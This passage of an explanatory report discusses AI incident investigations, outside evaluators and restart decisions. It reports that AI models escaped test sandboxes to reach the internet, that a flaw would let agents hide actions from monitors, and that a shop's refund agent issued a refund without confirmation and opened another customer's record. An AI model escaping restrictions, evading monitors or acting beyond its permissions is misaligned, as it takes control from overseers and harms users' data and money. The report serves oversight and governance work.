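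Anthropic stopped sooner and on less evidence. It began reviewing old test runs on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It identified the three break-ins only the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. This low failure rate did not justify continuing, because nobody yet knew how much harm the failures had done.

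Anthropic also published a condition that others could check. Outside testers must cut off internet access by default, have the model try to escape under close supervision before the test begins, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is out of bounds, and use a monitor that can end the run. However, Anthropic resumed the tests while it was still planning METR's independent review, so the review could not have informed the decision to resume.

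### The dispute over outside investigators

METR wants developers to record incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain the models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts first.

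One of METR's proposed questions, whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause, bears directly on a restart. Wijk and colleagues could not answer it for the July attack because their investigation did not cover training and they could not run the main model. Critics also objected that the investigators could study only the events of 7 to 13 July, although agents had misused OpenAI's systems before and after those dates. They added that OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators again. The investigators' return visits count in OpenAI's favour, but each visit changed their account enough to support METR's case.

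A separate trial tested a closer arrangement, with outside evaluators embedded in the company. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a way programming agents might have escaped their restrictions and acted with all of a user's permissions.

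The trial shows that two outsiders can find serious faults within weeks, but it gives less evidence about whether outsiders can hold a developer to its promises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers were not free to disclose what was missing. OpenAI told them that it had repaired the flaws affecting its released products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* notes that they had not verified this. They had examined the monitoring system as it stood in July, so their work was not a check on the October restart.

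Developers have promised evaluators more access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that independent evaluators would get access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to embedded evaluators the same month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies worry that such evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which is reasonable because the same few organisations may evaluate several companies. Evaluators may still have no power to delay a restart, even if they can read everything.

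Supporters of outside authority say that a company under commercial pressure should not be the only judge of risks that fall on others. Opponents reply that outsiders know the systems less well, take longer, and would be blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits. A trial could settle part of this disagreement. Before each major restart, outside evaluators would write down whether they would allow it and give the record to a third party, but the company would still decide. Suppose they objected to ten of 40 restarts, and serious incidents followed four of those ten but only two of the other 30. Their objections would have been a useful warning. If incidents were equally common in both groups, a veto would mostly have caused delay.

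The trial would need several companies, since no single one restarts work that often, and the evaluators would need enough access to make an informed judgement. The trial could not settle whether those who bear a risk have a right to refuse it, so legislators would have to decide that. Even if OpenAI's staff predicted incidents better than anyone else, Hugging Face could still object that they had no right to accept the risk on its behalf.

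### Who decides what in the refund run

The shop can settle most of its own case by assigning each decision to one person before the next incident.

| Decision | Role |
|---|---|
| Did the 80 euros arrive once? | Payments manager, using the provider's or the bank's records |
| Should the shop send the refund again? | Payments manager, after the provider has answered |
| Did the run break the shop's rules? | Customer service manager, who is responsible for the confirmation rule |
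| Should the agent stop now? | Any employee on duty, or an automatic gate |
| Must the shop report that the agent opened another customer's record? | The managing director, on the advice of the data protection officer |
| May the agent continue? | Head of operations, by name and in writing |

The engineer who built the agent should explain how it works and make the repairs, but should not approve the restart. If the fault is in the model, the model's developer has to fix it, but the shop can stop using the agent in the meantime.

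The head of operations has good reason to keep the agent suspended at first. Two repairs would deal with most of the danger. The software could block each refund until the customer has confirmed it, and it could limit the agent to the records of the customer it is serving. The shop could then test the agent on a copy of its systems. If the agent handled 299 varied requests without a breach, the shop could be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate was below 1 per cent.

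The expected-loss rule can help set limits on the new permission. If the agent and its check were as reliable as those in the example, and an employee could check a refund for 2 euros and catch every error, manual checks would save more than they cost on refunds above about 87 euros. The head of operations might therefore let the agent issue smaller refunds, such as one of 80 euros, alone for 30 days and require an employee to check the rest. The limit accounts only for lost money, so the restriction on opening records should apply to refunds of every size.
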